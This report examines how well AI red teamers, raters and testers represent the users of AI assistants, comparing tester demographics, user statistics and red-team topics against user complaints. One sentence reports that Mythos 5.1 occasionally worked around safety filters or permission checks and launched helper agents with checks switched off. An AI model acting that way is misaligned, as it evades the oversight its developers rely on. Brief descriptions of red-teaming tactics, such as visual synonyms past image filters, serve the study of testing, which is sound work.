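# How well the people who test AI assistants represent the people who use them

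## What testers do before release, and what it means for them to represent users

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program built around a large language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to what people type. Before a developer releases a new model, a tester pool of red teamers, raters, outside experts and the developer's own staff tries it out, tries to provoke failures and judges its answers. The developer uses their findings to correct the model, build filters around it and decide whether it is ready for release. Users are far more numerous and varied than testers, but the developer has to judge how the model will behave with users from how it behaves with testers.

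### Where people enter the process

Raters shape a model while it is still in training. A rater is a person paid to judge model answers, for example as safe or unsafe, or as better or worse than another answer to the same question. The developer trains the model towards the answers that raters prefer, so their taste and their sense of danger enter the model early. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, hires such workers through data-work platforms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, they choose between answers, evaluate safety and also attack the model. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and known risks.)

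Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly to find its failures before others do. The term comes from the US military, which by the 1960s had "red teams" play the Soviet Union in exercises. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six published exercises on AI models and found three kinds of team: hand-picked specialists, crowds from online work platforms or public events, and language models set to attack other models. Crowd members had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Two of the other exercises ran for six or seven months before release. All six exercises revealed harmful behaviour, and no developer decided to withhold its model.

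The specialists, or domain experts, are testers chosen for their professional knowledge, such as clinicians, biologists or security researchers. Some work for outside firms such as Trajectory Labs, a contractor that spent roughly 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with cyberattacks. But Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and its employees also design many of the test conversations. Its policy experts write the persona, aims and tactics of an imaginary user, an older Claude model plays that user, and the experts then read the transcripts.

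People in many different roles do this work. The 17 people interviewed in China for *Organization Matters* (2025) included in-house and outsourced red teamers, engineers, product managers, academic researchers and one specialist in crisis management. More than half had done the work for less than a year. A developer may also give a model to selected customers before launch. OpenAI did this with nearly 200 early-access partners and collected their feedback on real uses, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

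### How OpenAI puts a red team together

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account by a developer of how it picks outside testers. It lists four purposes for using them, none of which is to estimate how often the model will fail an ordinary user. The first is to discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. The second is to stress-test existing safeguards. Testers of the image generator DALL-E got sexual content past its filters with "visual synonyms", requests for something that looks like the forbidden thing. The third is to bring in knowledge that staff may lack, for example of regional politics, law or medicine. The fourth is to provide an independent assessment, which reduces real or apparent conflicts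 of interest.

A campaign then has four steps:

1. OpenAI decides who will be on the team, in light of its open questions about the model and the threats it wants to examine.
2. It decides which version of the model they get. An early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, and a later one shows whether the safeguards hold. Only the released product fully matches what users meet, and by then users already have it.
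3. It gives the testers an interface, instructions and a format for recording what they find. The instructions may be open-ended or may name the areas and threats to test.
4. It sorts the results and turns some of them into automated tests, which it can run again on later models.

On the first step, Ahmad and colleagues write that the ideal mix of testers may vary by professional background, education level, gender, age, geographic location and languages spoken. Which of these matter depends on the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misleading images and with bias in how pictures portray people. Employees generally make the first choice of what to test, because they know the model and have seen the early results, and the outside testers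 may then add to the list or refine it. The choice of testers therefore depends on which risks someone at the company already suspects.

### Three meanings of "represent"

Whether such a team represents users depends on what "represent" means. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) traced the concept through those fields and found no single definition. Three senses of the term matter for tester pools.

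The most familiar kind of representation is a demographic match. If a fifth of users are over 60, so are a fifth of the testers, and likewise for sex, language and country. The match holds only for the characteristics somebody thought to count. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this problem with a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a congress of all humanity, whose founders cannot settle whether one delegate represents cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards. Testers who match the users may also contribute very unequally. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and about 50 of them produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks. Even if the 324 had matched the public exactly, most of the attacks would still have come from those 50. The researchers collected the data anonymously, so they could not examine whether a worker's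 background made any difference.

A pool can instead aim for coverage, which means that every kind of case turns up in testing, in whatever proportion. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) calls this "Noah's Ark". For an assistant, the cases include users' situations and their purposes, such as settling a debt, checking a dose or writing to an estranged parent. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) showed that a user's situation can change how safe an answer is. They collected three leading models' answers to common questions about health and money. Another model then scored each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, once with no information about the user and once with a user profile written by someone with professional experience in the field. The answers scored 5 ("safe") without a profile, but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly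 vulnerable users, who had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation or chronic illness. Putting up to five facts about the user into the question did not close the gap. Nobody had systematically checked the scoring model's results against human scores, and Kempermann and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than its size. The result is still relevant to any rater who sees only a question and an answer.

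A small pool of testers can cover many situations if its members know about lives other than their own. From the 1860s, for example, the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer reporters, chosen for their good judgement, to estimate the harvest of a whole neighbourhood. As Chasalow and Levy point out, these men were useful because they were unlike other farmers. By the 1920s the figures had accuracy problems, partly because neighbours had misled the reporters, and under a new method farmers reported only on their own farms. It then mattered whether the farmers who answered resembled the rest. A clinician who tests an assistant with patients in mind is like the old crop reporter and can go wrong in the same way, because what patients say in a clinic may differ from what they type to an assistant.

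In the remaining sense, which is political, people are represented when they have a say in what counts as harm. OpenAI takes up that question after testing, when it checks each finding against its policies and, if none fits, decides whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Red teamers may disagree with the outcome. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to bring public views into decisions about policy and ideal model behaviour. Feffer and colleagues see a similar limit on outside teams, which may be more willing than employees to recommend blocking a release but often have no power to block it.

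A pool of testers can meet any one of these standards and fail the others. Suppose a developer is about to release an assistant that many people will ask about debt. It recruits 100 testers who match its users in age, sex and language, but tells them all to spend an hour trying to extract instructions for a weapon, so nobody asks about debt. A second developer hires six debt advisers, all English-speaking women in their forties from one city. They don't match the users demographically, but between them they ask about bankruptcy, eviction, payday loans and a gambling spouse. In both companies, an employee decides whether it is harmful to suggest borrowing more to a person who is already behind on the rent. A third developer puts that question to a panel of people in debt and follows their ruling, but never lets them test the model with their own questions.

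### Lasting traits and passing states

All the characteristics on OpenAI's list are traits, which last or change slowly, and a recruiter can ask about them on a form. But much of the danger in conversations with an assistant comes from states that come and go within the same person, such as a suicidal crisis, drunkenness, a manic episode, or an obsession that has been building for weeks.

Suicidal thoughts can change quickly. In *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, 54 people who had recently attempted suicide rated their suicidal thoughts four times a day for 28 days. About a third of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, a large step on the scale, and a person could go from low to high intensity within a few hours. *Advances in Research on Adolescent Suicide and a High Priority Agenda*, a review of research on young people, describes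 emerging evidence that such thoughts vary at least as much within one person over a day as they do between people.

A developer could recruit a tester who shares a user's age, language, diagnosis and history, and still learn little about how that user would talk to the assistant in a crisis. The tester starts at an agreed time, knows that the conversation is a test and is probably calm. A 50-minute task is also too short for a fixation that takes weeks to form. Shared traits still matter because they affect which states a person is likely to enter. Somebody who has been through a crisis can also remember how it felt and what they wanted to hear, but this memory is a kind of expertise about users and doesn't put the tester back in that state.

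### The objection that red teaming was never a sample

Many red teamers would reply that their job is to search for the worst case, which doesn't require them to resemble users. One successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, whoever carries it out. Security specialists cited by Feffer and colleagues insist that red teaming "is not an audit". When the concern is deliberate misuse, the testers need to resemble attackers. If they mirrored the general public instead, most of the testing hours would go to people with neither the skill nor the wish to do harm.

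This is right for misuse but less convincing for harms that involve no attacker. When a person in crisis sincerely asks for advice and gets a bad answer, the worst case depends on that person's circumstances, and a tester who does not know about them has little reason to test for it. Testers' search for harms is also less thorough than "worst case" suggests. Feffer and colleagues found that testers short of time kept returning to the areas where harmful answers were easy to elicit.

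The US standards agency treats attack and ordinary use as separate kinds of test. In a pilot, NIST (2025) told red teamers to "break" the guardrails of three chatbots and told field testers to use them normally, for instance to plan a meal that suited their diet. It scored the risk of each chatbot out of 10. The travel planner and the meal planner were riskier under attack than in ordinary use (2.88 against 2.36, and 3.39 against 2.80). The chatbot for television viewers who wanted to avoid spoilers was riskier in ordinary use (4.29 against 3.55). That reversal came entirely from the field testers' questionnaires, since the annotators who read the dialogues rated the attacks as slightly riskier. The comparison is rough because the two groups of testers answered different questions, but it does not support the idea that a score under attack is always an upper limit on the risk ordinary users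 will experience.

### Which claims depend on who tested

If a tester reports that a model can be made to fail in a certain way, and others can reproduce the failure, the tester's age and language don't affect whether the report is true.

A finding of no serious failures depends heavily on who the testers were, because it means only that they looked for failures and didn't find any. Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak, which is a single trick that defeats the safeguards across many tasks. That result is informative about skilled attackers with a similar amount of time, but it has no bearing on how the model answers a frightened 15-year-old, and Anthropic does not claim that it does. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that in its tests of whether the model behaves as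 intended, the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The claim that "the new model is safer than the old one" falls in between. Testers give both models the same cases, so the comparison is sound for those cases but may not hold for others. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for users under 18. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases and warns that the scores don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

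The claim that failures are rare is the hardest to support, because a rate needs a denominator. OpenAI published two kinds of figure for GPT-5.5. On deliberately hard conversations involving harassment, the model gave a disallowed answer about 18 percent of the time. On a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, the estimate was 0.056 percent of conversation turns. OpenAI made the second estimate without testers. It took past conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI calls this method experimental and sometimes significantly biased. The sample also includes only people who already used the earlier model, and their average failure rate can be low even if a small group has a high one. Anthropic's rate for Mythos 5.1 covers an even narrower population, since the completions it monitored came from use inside the company.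 Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.01 percent of them, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks switched off.

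## Who tests and who uses: the two populations compared

Statistics about the people who use ChatGPT are now published several times a year. Information about testers is scarcer and older. One of the most detailed surveys of a tester pool dates from 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and more recent descriptions of testers are often only a sentence or two long.

### The crowdworkers of 2022

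Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. It found 307 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 on Upwork, a site for freelancers. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Anthropic also asked the workers to fill in a short demographic survey, and 115 did.

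Not one of the 115 was between 18 and 24. A quarter were 25 to 34 and 73 percent were 35 or older, though only two people were 65 or over. Women slightly outnumbered men, by 60 to 54, and one person was non-binary. Some 81.7 percent described themselves as white. About 64 percent had a degree, against 32.9 percent in the census figures that Anthropic used for comparison. (The running text of the paper puts the two shares at 79 and 66 percent, but the counts in its table give 81.7 and 64.)

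Ten respondents were Black, three were Asian and only one chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish". That last number may be too low, because some Hispanic respondents may have picked "White or Caucasian" instead. The answers add up to exactly 115, so each person seems to have picked only one category. The questions about disability covered hearing, vision, cognition, mobility and self-care, and 106 people reported no difficulty. Mental illness had no separate category, so the survey cannot show whether any of these testers had lived through a severe depression or a psychotic episode.

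The other 209 workers did not answer. Some of them may have been under 25, if younger people were less inclined to fill in the form. The survey results also give each respondent equal weight, although about 50 workers made most of the attacks. Of the 38,961 attacks, those 50 averaged more than 600 each, and the remaining 270 or so workers averaged fewer than 30. Because the data is anonymous, nobody can tell from it whether the 50 resembled the 115 respondents in age or education.

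Workers were paid by the set, which gave them a reason to be quick. Some wrote a template that asked for an insulting word beginning with a certain letter for a certain group, then reused it with different letters and groups. Anthropic checked and found that its main result, a comparison of how hard different models were to attack, did not depend on the busiest workers or the unusually skilled ones. This supports the comparison, for which Anthropic had assigned models to workers at random, but it doesn't show whether 50 other people would have found other kinds of failure.

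### Crowds and experts at other developers

In *LaMDA* (2022), Thoppilan and colleagues at Google also acknowledged that their crowdworkers might not fully reflect the people who would use LaMDA, an early conversational model, because the 25-to-34 age group was over-represented. In Anthropic's survey that group made up only a quarter, and older workers dominated. The age skew evidently varies from one crowd to another, so a developer that doesn't ask its workers' ages won't know which skew it has.

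Experts also differ from users in education and background. In the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that the specialists it had consulted tended to be highly educated and to have ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this selection had probably influenced which risks they looked for and how they interpreted them. *STAR* (Weidinger et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind study, matched some raters to the social groups that the attacks concerned, but it recruited all its raters from the United States, so people in other countries were not represented.

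Developers have admitted to a skew in both types of human team that Feffer and colleagues found, the crowd and the hand-picked specialists. These admissions are useful because they were voluntary, but they are several years old and each describes a single pool of testers.

### What two developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one paragraph on crowdworkers. In it, Anthropic promises fair pay and safe working conditions "regardless of location", which suggests that the workers live in more than one country. The card does not give their number, countries, ages or languages.

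The next version followed on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long commentary on the new card, Mowshowitz (2026) saw no meaningful differences from earlier cards in the introductory part, which contained the paragraph on crowdworkers in September.

Anthropic discloses much more about specialists in dangerous fields. To test whether Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, it brought in experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence, and published each expert's rating as a separate dot on a chart. In a related exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with experts in language models for 16 hours on ways to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Anthropic says that two of the teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The corresponding exercise for Mythos 5.2 was larger, with 16 participants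 in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and 16 in another about rare earths, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the card.

Anthropic also names the outside firms that tested security and reports how much they did. One of them, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. None of this work requires testers to resemble ordinary users.

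Anthropic discloses less about who reviews conversations involving suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, where the person in danger is usually the user. It attributes the review to "internal policy experts" but doesn't say how many there are or whether any of them has worked as a clinician. They evidently had access to clinical knowledge, because they noticed that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessor to suggest holding ice cubes as a substitute for self-harm, and Anthropic explains that such methods are clinically contested. But a reader can't tell whether that judgement came from a practising psychologist, a published guideline or a colleague who had read such a guideline.

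Part of this imbalance has a practical reason. An exercise on biological weapons measures what the model adds to a specialist's own knowledge, so the result means little to readers who don't know what the specialist could do alone. Policy experts who review a conversation about self-harm can work from written criteria, so their personal background may seem less important. However, it still matters who wrote the criteria and whether that person had ever talked to someone at risk of self-harm.

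Anthropic tests single requests, both harmful and harmless, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The main results pool all seven languages, so the average could hide a weak score in Korean, for example. Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere in the card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. It does not say who wrote the prompts in each language or whether native speakers checked the answers.

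Anthropic says little about its testers' ages, partly because its consumer service, claude.ai, is open only to adults. Anthropic lets other companies build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards. The child-safety results in the card mostly concern requests that could help somebody exploit a child, such as questions about grooming tactics. They provide little evidence of how Claude would talk to a lonely 14-year-old who had got past the age limit.

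OpenAI, which does serve teenagers, starts many of its tests for GPT-6 Astra from conversations with real users in which its existing models had not yet given ideal answers. The tests for users under 18 also draw on real use, and cover self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, age-restricted goods, and dangerous challenges. To test factual accuracy, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, with identifying details removed.

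Building tests from failures in past conversations reaches people whom no recruiter would have found. But this method is biased toward failures that somebody noticed, and a user who believes a false answer has no reason to flag it. People may also write differently to a new model than they did to last year's.

OpenAI still needs people or programs to invent new attacks and judge the answers. In its overview of Astra's safety, it mentions "adversarial human red-teaming" without describing the red teamers. To test long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, it used simulated users, which are language models told to play a user.

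Employees' use also feeds into testing. OpenAI simulated how Astra would behave on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of its coding tool, Codex, and flagged about half as many cases of serious misbehaviour as with the previous model. It cautions, with unusual directness for a developer, that the result is informative mainly about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the tool differently.

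The early uses that companies choose to describe are also far more ambitious than what most people want from a chatbot. Anthropic's announcement of two models, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists software migrations by its engineers, three working electronic devices and two open problems in the physics of black holes among the achievements of prerelease testing. Companies naturally pick impressive examples for product announcements.

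### The adults who use ChatGPT

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). They use it most for practical guidance, writing and finding information. Outside work, people mostly ask for information or clarification. They are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task.

OpenAI's statistics come from free and paid accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. They leave out organisations' accounts and the use of Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use, as OpenAI notes in *Signals individual data*, a set of charts last updated in October 2026. This limitation is tolerable for a comparison with testers, which is mainly concerned with individuals who use their own accounts.

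The best-known figure on age comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found that people aged 18 to 25 sent 46 percent of the messages from adults who had stated their age. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in the first quarter of 2026, but that those over 35 were catching up. By August, OpenAI reported that the over-35s' share had risen in almost every country within a year, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. The 46 percent figure is therefore probably too high for late 2026, though young adults remain a very large group.

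These are shares of messages, so heavy users count for more than light ones, just as prolific attackers did in Anthropic's dataset. If people in their early twenties send more messages per person than older users, they make up a smaller share of users than of messages. The ages are also self-reported, so a 16-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult.

OpenAI does not ask ChatGPT users their gender. It infers gender from first names, leaving out names that are not typically masculine or feminine. By this method, usage by men and women became roughly equal in 2025, and people with typically feminine names now account for more than half of it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that feminine names predominate most strongly in countries such as Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, and masculine names in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo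 and Mali. A pool of testers that was half female could therefore roughly match the worldwide balance and still misrepresent the users in each of those countries.

More than half of ChatGPT's active adult users now write mainly in a language other than English. The most common other languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Anthropic runs its single-request tests in seven languages, which include Arabic but not Spanish or Portuguese. Claude's users may speak a different mix of languages, so the ChatGPT figures suggest a possible gap in testing but don't prove one. Among languages with at least a million active ChatGPT users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained share fastest since July 2023, and none of them is among Anthropic's seven.

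The geographic figures are harder to use because they don't include the number of users in each country, which a developer would need to divide its testers among countries in proportion to users. OpenAI reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. But this growth is relative to each region's starting point, so a region that started with few users can grow very fast and still have few. OpenAI also ranks countries by messages per person, and in early 2026 Austria was 11th, Japan 35th, Brazil 42nd and Tanzania 96th. Brazil almost certainly has many more users than Austria, because it has more than 20 times the population.

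People also change how they use an assistant over time. Six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 had conversations of about four turns, normally on a new topic each time. Someone who has used an assistant every day for six months has habits, and perhaps some trust in it, that a tester has no time to develop.

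### Teenagers

OpenAI left users under 18 out of every chart in its June 2026 release, as Chatterji and colleagues had done in 2025. The most detailed public statistics on ChatGPT therefore don't show how many of its users are minors, which is the figure that matters most for a comparison with testers.

OpenAI must have some basis for an estimate. According to the Astra card, OpenAI applies stricter rules to anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18, because teenagers may face distinct or heightened risks in areas such as emotional reliance, eating disorders and sexual content. There may be good privacy reasons for keeping minors out of research on usage, but counting accounts by predicted age group would not require anyone to read a teenager's messages.

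Surveys provide some of the missing data for the United States. The Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* found that 64 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots. Pew reported in 2026 that 12 percent had used one for emotional support or advice, or about 2.5 million of the country's roughly 21 million people of that age.

Pew and OpenAI measured different things. Pew reports the share of teenagers who use chatbots of any brand, while a comparison with testers needs the share of one assistant's users who are teenagers. The 12 percent also cannot be compared directly with the finding by Chatterji and colleagues that only 1.9 percent of adults' messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. The first figure is the share of teenagers who have ever confided in a chatbot and the second is a share of messages, so they do not show that teenagers confide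 in chatbots six times as often as adults.

As for teenage testers, the youngest age bracket in Anthropic's 2022 survey started at 18.

### Users in a crisis

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations containing explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

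ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimates correspond to about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning, 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of strong attachment. These groups may overlap, so the numbers can't be added together to get a total. OpenAI also warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the estimates considerably.

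The estimates depend on what people type, so they may miss someone who intends to die but asks only about the dose of a medicine, and may include someone who is writing a novel about suicide. A weekly figure also doesn't measure how many people are in crisis over a year. The yearly number could be many times higher if a crisis typically lasts a few days, or only a little higher if the same people return week after week.

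There is no matching figure for testers. Suppose that a pool of 324 testers resembled ChatGPT's users in every respect, including how often they were in a crisis. In an average week, 0.15 percent of them would show signs of suicidal planning, which is about one tester every two weeks. A responsible developer would not ask that person to continue with the task.

Developers are more likely to bring in clinicians for this purpose. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on the changes it described in the same publication. That is a substantial number, while Anthropic's card gives no number for its policy experts. But OpenAI's experts know about crises from their profession, and their number cannot be compared with the number of users who are having one.

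### Which comparisons are fair

The table lists the main figures for both populations, with testers first.

| Group | Year and place | What the figure describes | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 2022, US | Survey respondents aged 18 to 24 | 0 of 115 | *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 2022, US | Women; white respondents; respondents with a degree | 52%; 81.7%; 64% | *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* |
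| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 2022, US | Attacks by the 50 or so most active of 324 workers | About 80% | *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* |
| LaMDA's crowdworkers | 2022 | Over-represented age group | 25 to 34 | Thoppilan and colleagues |
| GPT-4's outside experts | 2023 | Countries to which they tended to have ties | English-speaking, Western | *GPT-4 System Card* |
| STAR's testers | 2024 | Country of residence | US only | Weidinger and colleagues |
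| Tests of Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | Languages of the single-request tests | 7 | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT users, adults | 2025, worldwide | Messages from people aged 18 to 25 | 46% | Chatterji and colleagues |
| ChatGPT users | Early 2026, worldwide | Age group with the largest share of messages | Under 35 | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT users, adults | June 2026, worldwide | Usage by people with typically feminine names | Over half | OpenAI |
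| ChatGPT users, adults | June 2026, worldwide | Users who write mainly in a language other than English | Over half | OpenAI |
| Teenagers, 13 to 17 | 2025–26, US | Use chatbots; have used one for emotional support | 64%; 12% | Pew |
| ChatGPT users | 2025, worldwide | Weekly users with signs of suicidal planning; psychosis or mania; emotional attachment | 0.15%; 0.07%; 0.15% | OpenAI |

The two populations match most closely on gender. Women made up 52 percent of Anthropic's respondents, and slightly more than half of ChatGPT's current use comes from people with typically feminine names. The match is partly a coincidence, because Anthropic recruited its workers before ChatGPT existed, and ChatGPT's early users were mostly men.

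None of the respondents to Anthropic's crowdworker survey were aged 18 to 24. Three years later, users aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages from adults to another company's product. The comparison is rough, because the figures also come from different countries, one is a share of people and the other a share of messages, and most of the crowdworkers didn't answer the survey. Even so, a crowd with no respondents aged 18 to 24 is a poor match for a product with so many young users. This applies only to that crowd, and Anthropic's present workers may be much younger, but its card gives no information about their ages.

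The figures on education and ethnicity can be used to compare testers with the American population but not with users. About 64 percent of respondents had a degree, twice the census figure. Early users of a new technology may be well educated too, so showing that testers are more educated than users would require knowing what share of users have degrees.

The comparison by country is fair for a pool recruited only in the United States, because weighting cannot make up for having no members from other countries. It is unfair when applied to the whole industry. Anthropic promises decent conditions "regardless of location", and OpenAI says it wants varied languages and locations. Both statements suggest that some testers live outside the United States, though neither gives a number.

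Most of the missing data would be easy to collect. Anthropic's 2022 survey asked about gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability, and three more questions could have covered country, language and experience of mental illness. Linking the answers to the attacks would take more thought, because testers who type hateful or sexual prompts for a living have reason to want anonymity. A survey that recorded their names might drive away the people the pool most needs. If it used code numbers instead, researchers could count attacks by age group without knowing who made them.

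## How testers' backgrounds and instructions affect what gets tried

Testers can find only the failures they provoke, so who the testers are matters first because it affects what they try. What they try depends on their experience and language, and also on the task, time limit and reward the developer sets. A developer that wants its tests to cover more of its users' problems needs to know whether testers' backgrounds or their instructions have more influence, because rewriting instructions is much cheaper than recruiting different people.

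### STAR's random instructions

Google DeepMind's STAR study helps separate the effects of testers' backgrounds from those of their instructions. Weidinger and colleagues asked 225 red teamers to attack an unnamed proprietary model and collected 8,360 conversations in January 2024, averaging about 16 turns each. They paid the testers for their time, so the testers had no financial reason to rush.

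A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with random values. The instructions specified a rule that the red teamer should get the model to break, a level of aggression (low, medium or high) and a kind of use to imitate, such as looking something up or seeking entertainment. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Red teamers chose the topic and the words.

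This approach spread the attacks fairly evenly across the groups, except for those from which the researchers could not recruit enough people, such as Asian men. It also showed that the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although it treated no single race or gender significantly worse than another. Open-ended testing could easily have missed this pattern.

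Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks on it, and outsiders made the other half. Membership made no significant difference to success, though the researchers had expected members to write attacks closer to those of real malicious users because they would know the stereotypes and insults aimed at their own group. Members got the model to break some rule in 41 percent of their attacks and outsiders in 35 percent (p = 0.10). A p-value of 0.10 means that a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in about one study in ten if the two groups were equally good at the task. Outsiders were slightly more successful at getting the model to break the specific rule they had been told to attack, at 29 percent against 26 percent for members (p = 0.30).

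The result does not prove that background is irrelevant. The six-point gap could be real and the study too small to confirm it. More importantly, the instructions had already fixed the rule, the target and the tone, so the study tested whether members carry out an assigned attack better than outsiders. It could not show whether they would have thought of different attacks if left to themselves. The testers also wrote only in English. (Group membership did affect how people rated the model's answers, which is a separate question from what they tried.)

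### What red teamers tried and what users complained about

Weidinger and colleagues also compared their conversations with two earlier red-teaming datasets and with complaints from real users. One dataset came from Anthropic's crowdworkers and the other from a public contest at DEF CON 31, a hackers' convention held in August 2023. The complaints were 2023 conversations that users of a proprietary model had flagged because it did something undesirable.

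The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each source. Software grouped conversations with similar content into 20 clusters. Two reviewers read and named each cluster, and a third helped settle disagreements. The table gives the researchers' counts as percentages of each dataset, starting with the topics users flagged most.

| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
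| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | <0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Politically sensitive subjects | 5.7% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 6.6% |
| Model unable to respond | 5.3% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0% |
| Facts and topics of public interest | 5.0% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Creative writing and explicit sexual content | 4.8% | 16.3% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
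| Medicine and wellness | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Recommendations and fact-seeking | 3.4% | 0.3% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Passwords and account security; stories | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Maths | 2.2% | 0.2% | 9.2% | <0.1% |
| Hatred of demographic groups | 2.2% | 9.2% | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Crime and malicious use | 1.7% | 15.0% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
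| Racism | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% |
| Drugs and explosives | 1.5% | 9.2% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Politics, mainly US | 1.5% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Personal and financial data; celebrities | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% |
| Text editing and scripts; sexual content | 0.6% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| **Overlap with users' complaints (own calculation)** | | **30%** | **45%** | **31%** |

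Advice and recommendations made up 954 of the 3,165 user complaints, or 30 percent, but hardly any of the attacks. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21 percent of Anthropic's attacks and 0.4 percent of users' complaints. Three topics (advice, image analysis and software, and a model unable to respond) account for almost half of what users flagged, but no more than 1.3 percent of any red-teaming dataset.

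The last row of the table is a new calculation from the published counts. It adds up the smaller of the two percentages for each of the 20 topics. Two datasets with identical proportions would score 100 percent, and two with no topic in common would score zero. Advice, for example, adds only 0.5 points because it makes up 0.5 percent of Anthropic's dataset, the smaller of the two shares.

The overlap score depends on how finely the topics are divided. With 200 clusters instead of 20, it could only have stayed the same or fallen, because conversations that share a broad topic may be about different things. Refusals, for example, supply 11 of DEF CON's 45 points, but a user who flags a refusal thinks the model should have answered, whereas a refusal to a contestant often means the model's defences worked. Without that topic, the scores fall to 34 for DEF CON, 27 for Anthropic and 30 for STAR.

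A low score is also partly to be expected from people looking for harm. Many complaints were probably about unhelpful answers, and a red team has little reason to spend an eighth of its time on software problems. The near-absence of requests for advice is more worrying, because bad advice can harm a user who asked for it sincerely. The counts do not show how many of the 954 flagged conversations were dangerous and how many were merely unhelpful.

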